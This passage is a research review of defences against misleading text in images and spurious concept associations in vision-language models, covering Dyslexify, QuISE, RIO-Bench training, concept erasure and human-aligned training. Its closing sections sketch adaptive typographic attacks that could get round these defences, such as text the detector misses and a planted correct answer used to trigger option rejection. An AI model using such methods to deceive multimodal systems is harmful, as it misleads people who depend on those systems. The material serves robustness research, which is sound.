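Hufe and colleagues found that a cruder defence, which blurs any text a detector finds in the image, did better than Dyslexify. Averaged over their five models, accuracy on ImageNet-100 with added words was 52.3% without a defence, 72.4% with Dyslexify and 76.8% with blurring. Ordinary accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. However, the detector has to run on every image, and blurring also removes text that a user may want the model to read.

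QuISE, by Lu and colleagues, tries to keep useful text. It works from outside the model, so it can also protect commercial models whose weights are secret. Suppose a photograph shows a mug with a note saying "phone", and the user asks what the object is. QuISE asks the model which pieces of text might influence its answer and uses a text detector to locate them. It then makes two copies of the photograph, replacing "phone" with a different word in each. Neither word has anything to do with mugs, phones or the question. If *y*<sub>0</sub> is the model's answer to the original photograph and *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> are its answers to the copies, the final answer is

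$$\hat y=\begin{cases}y_1 & \text{if } y_1=y_2 \text{ and both are valid}\\ y_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the model recognizes a mug in both copies, QuISE returns "mug". If the user had asked what was written on the note, the model would give different answers for the two copies, and QuISE would keep the original answer.

Lu and colleagues tested four models on 8,558 attacked pictures. Depending on the model, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the answers that the attack had turned from right to wrong, and introduced errors into 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that were right despite the attack. Asking a model to inspect the picture for suspicious text before answering corrected only 18.8% to 29.2% and introduced errors into up to 13.0%.

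Some attacks remain hard to defend against. When a multimodal model wrote misleading text tailored to each image, QuISE raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 54.8% to 76.7%. It raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy from 4.5% to 39.2%, but that model was still wrong most of the time.

The low rate of spoiled answers also covers only attacked pictures, so it misses QuISE's main drawback, which appears when a user asks about genuine text. On two tests of reading text in ordinary pictures, Qwen2.5-VL kept only 80.5% of its usual performance with QuISE, presumably because both edited copies sometimes hide the words the model needs and it makes the same wrong guess twice. With one edited copy and no check for agreement, it kept 40.5%. Requiring three copies to agree instead of two raised the figure from 80.5% to 83.2%, but corrected slightly fewer attacked answers. On pictures where the answer didn't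 depend on text, QuISE spoiled none of 9,006 answers.

### Deciding when to read

A self-driving car has to recognise a pedestrian whose shirt says "STOP", and it also has to read stop signs. Switching off its ability to read would keep the shirt from confusing it, but it could then no longer read the signs. It needs to use text only when the text is relevant to the task.

*Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe et al., 2025) introduces RIO-Bench, a test of this ability that uses 3,166 photographs containing text. Each photograph comes with one question about an object and one about the writing. Models answer both with and without misleading words added to the scene. For an object question, the added word names something that isn't there. For a reading question, it contradicts the right answer, such as "Go" when the sign says "Stop", and is placed away from the real text so that people can still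 tell which text the question is about.

They compared three defences. One is a prompt from *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024), which has the model describe what it sees before answering. Waseda and colleagues' version tells the model to leave text out of its description. The other two train the model on 16,000 examples. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where the object questions are multiple choice:

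| Defence | Objects, misleading word | Reading, no attack | Reading, misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Prompt | 64.0% | 72.1% | 70.3% |
| Training on attacked object questions | 98.7% | 68.5% | 60.9% |
| Training on both kinds of attacked question | 98.7% | 84.1% | 85.1% |

A model trained only on object questions learns to ignore writing, even when the question is about the writing. Reading accuracy fell most in a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, from 54.5% to 15.3%. When trained on both kinds of question, the same model had a reading accuracy of 53.2% and scored 97.0% on object questions about attacked images. So the conflict between reading and robustness seems to come largely from how developers train the defence.

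There is reason to doubt some of these gains, though. After training on both kinds of question, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 98.1% on object questions without an attack and 99.4% on the hardest attacks. A misleading word shouldn't make an object easier to recognise. But in this test the added word is always one of the wrong options, so a model may learn to rule out any option written in the picture. The hardest attacks use the wrong option most similar to the right one, so ruling it out helps most.

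The results on a second test, Typo-D, fit this suspicion. After the same training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 94.5% without an attack and 98.0% with one. Labelling an apple "apple" would be a simple check. A model that can distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text should answer correctly, but a model that has learned to reject written words might not.

Crossing out options can't be the whole explanation, because the training also helped when there were no options. Waseda and colleagues asked the models to name objects freely, giving credit for real objects and penalising the misleading word. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score under attack from 29.4 to 52.8, compared with 60.0 without an attack.

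The researchers also tested which part of the model has to learn this. They trained Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder and language model separately:

| Part trained | Objects, misleading word | Reading, misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 78.1% |
| Vision encoder only | 62.3% | 78.1% |
| Language model only | 98.5% | 84.7% |
| Both | 98.5% | 85.3% |

This makes sense because only the language model receives the question. That may also explain why switching off the encoder's reading heads helped multimodal models so little. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* instead gives the encoder the user's instruction, so that it can embed either the object or the writing.

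### Erasing a concept

These defences all deal with writing. A model that connects polar bears with snow needs a different repair, and one option is to remove "snow" from its embeddings. If a direction *v* of length 1 represents snow, and *h* is the embedding of a picture, the corrected embedding is

$$\bar h = h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

One method subtracts the component of an image's embedding that lies in the direction representing snow. The right direction is difficult to find. A common way to estimate it is to take the average embedding of pictures with snow and subtract the average embedding of pictures without it.

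Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for snow and one for polar bears. In a developer's collection, snowy pictures average (1, 0.8), because most of them show polar bears, and the others average (0, 0). The difference between the averages therefore points partly towards polar bears. If the developer erases this direction to remove the snow signal, a picture of a polar bear on grass changes from (0, 1) to about (−0.49, 0.61). This removes 39% of the evidence for the bear, even though the picture contains no snow.

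In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage for 16 ways of finding a direction, using embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. They erased a concept from pictures that didn't contain it and checked how much a classifier's accuracy changed, where the ideal result is no change.

A classifier had to tell men from women in photographs of faces while the researchers erased other attributes one at a time. With DINOv2 embeddings, erasing directions computed from the difference between averages changed accuracy by 15.3 points on average. Erasing directions from a linear support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between pictures with and without the concept, changed it by only 0.02 points. On skin images, accuracy changed by 9.0 points with the first method and 1.6 with the second.

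Erasing one concept can also make another harder to detect. For each facial attribute, Zaigrajew and colleagues found the other attribute whose removal made it hardest to detect. In this worst case, an attribute kept 97% of its original AUROC with the support vector machine and 82% with the difference between averages.

A direction that leaves everything else alone may not remove much of the problem either. To measure this, the researchers used ImageNet pictures with and without a written watermark, and calculated how much of the lost accuracy remained after erasing the watermark's direction:

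$$\text{share remaining}=\frac{a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{erased}}}{a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{marked}}}$$

If the watermark lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% and erasing it brings accuracy back to 87%, a tenth of the loss remains. These are the results for SigLIP embeddings, with "husky" watermarks on cats and "church" watermarks on goldfish:

| How the direction was found | Loss remaining, "husky" | Loss remaining, "church" |
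|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 39% | 69% |
| Difference between averages | 11% | 19% |
| Differences within matched pairs | 4% | 15% |

The support vector machine, which did well on faces, left the most damage here. The best method compared each picture with a copy that was identical except for a watermark. Such pairs are easy to make for watermarks but rarely exist for snow or a facial feature. On the face photographs, where the researchers had to pair pictures at random, the same method detected the attributes barely better than chance.

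Erasing a direction helped very little against random noise and blur. Even the best results with SigLIP left 93% of the loss from noise and 81% of the loss from blur in place. Those distortions probably affect many features, so removing a single direction can't undo the damage.

### Rearranging the concepts

Erasing works on one concept at a time. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to correct the relations between many concepts at once. They had noticed that models are fairly good at grouping similar things, such as breeds of dog, but poor at capturing broader relations. One classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because their images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

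Their method starts from an experiment in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. The researchers adjusted the embeddings of a large vision model until it imitated these choices. This model, the teacher, agreed with people 61.7% of the time, close to the limit of 66.7% set by people's disagreements with one another. The teacher then judged new sets of three ImageNet pictures, and other models learned to give similar probabilities. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the teacher's probability that picture *i* is the odd one out and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the student's, the training reduces

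$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, so a student also learns how close each decision was. It should be confident about the chair when given a dog, a fish and a chair, but much less sure when given three breeds of dog.

After this training, the models represented lizards as more similar to other animals and less similar to plants. When the odd picture came from a broadly different category, the retrained models matched people's choices 66% to 69% of the time, compared with 36% to 57% for the original models.

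Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that robustness improved. They used tests called BREEDS, in which a model learns a broad category from some of its members, such as "dog" from certain breeds, and then has to recognise others. All the models they tried improved on these tests. The models also improved on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 points, which the researchers say is comparable to the gains from methods designed specifically for robustness.

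This is some of the best evidence that how a model organises its concepts can help make it robust. Crabbé and colleagues found that having many concepts wasn't enough to make a model robust, and this training changes how a finished model relates its concepts. But the teacher was a strong vision model, so the students may have gained from imitating it as well as from the human judgements. Both tests use natural photographs, so they don't show whether the method helps against handwritten notes or computed noise.

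Training a distance measure on human judgements reduces the mismatch between the two that Tramèr and colleagues identified, but the result is still far from the perfect measure their argument would require.

### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers usually test defences with attacks designed for undefended models. A serious attacker would use an adaptive attack, which means finding out how the defence works and looking for a way around it. Defences against pixel changes, such as DiffPure, have often failed against such attacks.

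The studies of Dyslexify, the training-free method, QuISE and training on RIO-Bench don't report adaptive attacks. Hufe and colleagues say such a test wasn't feasible for Dyslexify, because an attacker can't calculate a gradient for written text as they can for pixel values.

But an attacker doesn't need a gradient. They can try different words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works. Suppose a defence stops 75% of notes, and each new note has the same independent chance of getting through. The probability that at least one of *n* notes succeeds is

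$$1-0.75^{\,n}$$

This is 76% for five notes and 94% for ten. Real attempts on the same picture wouldn't be independent, so these figures are probably too high. They still show why an average over fixed attacks overstates how safe a model is when an attacker can keep trying.

These defences may also have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. QuISE keeps the original answer if it can't locate the text, so an attacker could search for lettering that the model reads but the text detector misses. Dyslexify chose its heads using ordinary printed fonts, but the model might use other heads to process unusual lettering. If training on RIO-Bench taught a model to reject any option it sees in writing, an attacker could write the correct answer on an object to make the model choose something else.

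Running such attacks wouldn't be difficult. A researcher could give a multimodal model a description of the defence, let it propose and test a few hundred notes per picture, and count the pictures for which every note failed. Lu and colleagues' test took a step in this direction by having a model write text to suit each picture, but the model didn't adapt the text to the defence.

### Local faults or an endless list

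One reason for optimism is that the failures are surprisingly local. A small minority of CLIP's attention heads account for most of the effect of text in an image, and switching them off barely reduces accuracy on ordinary images. In multimodal models, developers can leave the encoder unchanged and train the language model to use text in an image only when it is relevant. Simple written notes also tend not to mislead newer and larger language models, even without any special defence. If this trend continues, better reasoning may fix many failures that developers now repair by hand.

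However, better reasoning has had mixed results so far. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still easy to mislead on harder questions about videos, and letting models reason before they counted parts in altered pictures helped only a little. Reasoning helps more when the picture contains good evidence than when the model has already misread it.

One reason for pessimism is that each repair covers only a failure somebody has already identified. Text in the image played a part in only about a tenth of the failures Dreyer and colleagues found in CLIP, so a repair for text would leave most of them. Their 30,000 components and ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 30 million pairs, any of which could be a misleading association, and that is too many to check by hand. Erasing even one requires example images with and without the concept, and Zaigrajew and colleagues typically used 500 of each.

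A repair doesn't always carry over to other tests of the same kind of failure. When Waseda and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model on attacked object questions, its accuracy on their own test rose from 73.7% to 98.1%. But its accuracy under attack on Typo-D, which also uses misleading words, fell from 62.2% to 43.1%. Training on both kinds of question raised the Typo-D accuracy to 91.7%, so the choice of training examples can make a large difference.

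There is more reason to doubt that robustness can be engineered for loose associations than for writing in images. Writing is one recognisable kind of input, so a detector can find it and a language model can be trained to discount it. Snow behind a polar bear looks like any other part of a photograph, and it is often useful evidence. Training on human similarity judgements is more promising here because it doesn't require a list of failures. A good test would be to train a model on those judgements, then measure its errors on associations its developers had never looked for, such as those found afterwards by an automatic search like Dreyer and colleagues'.
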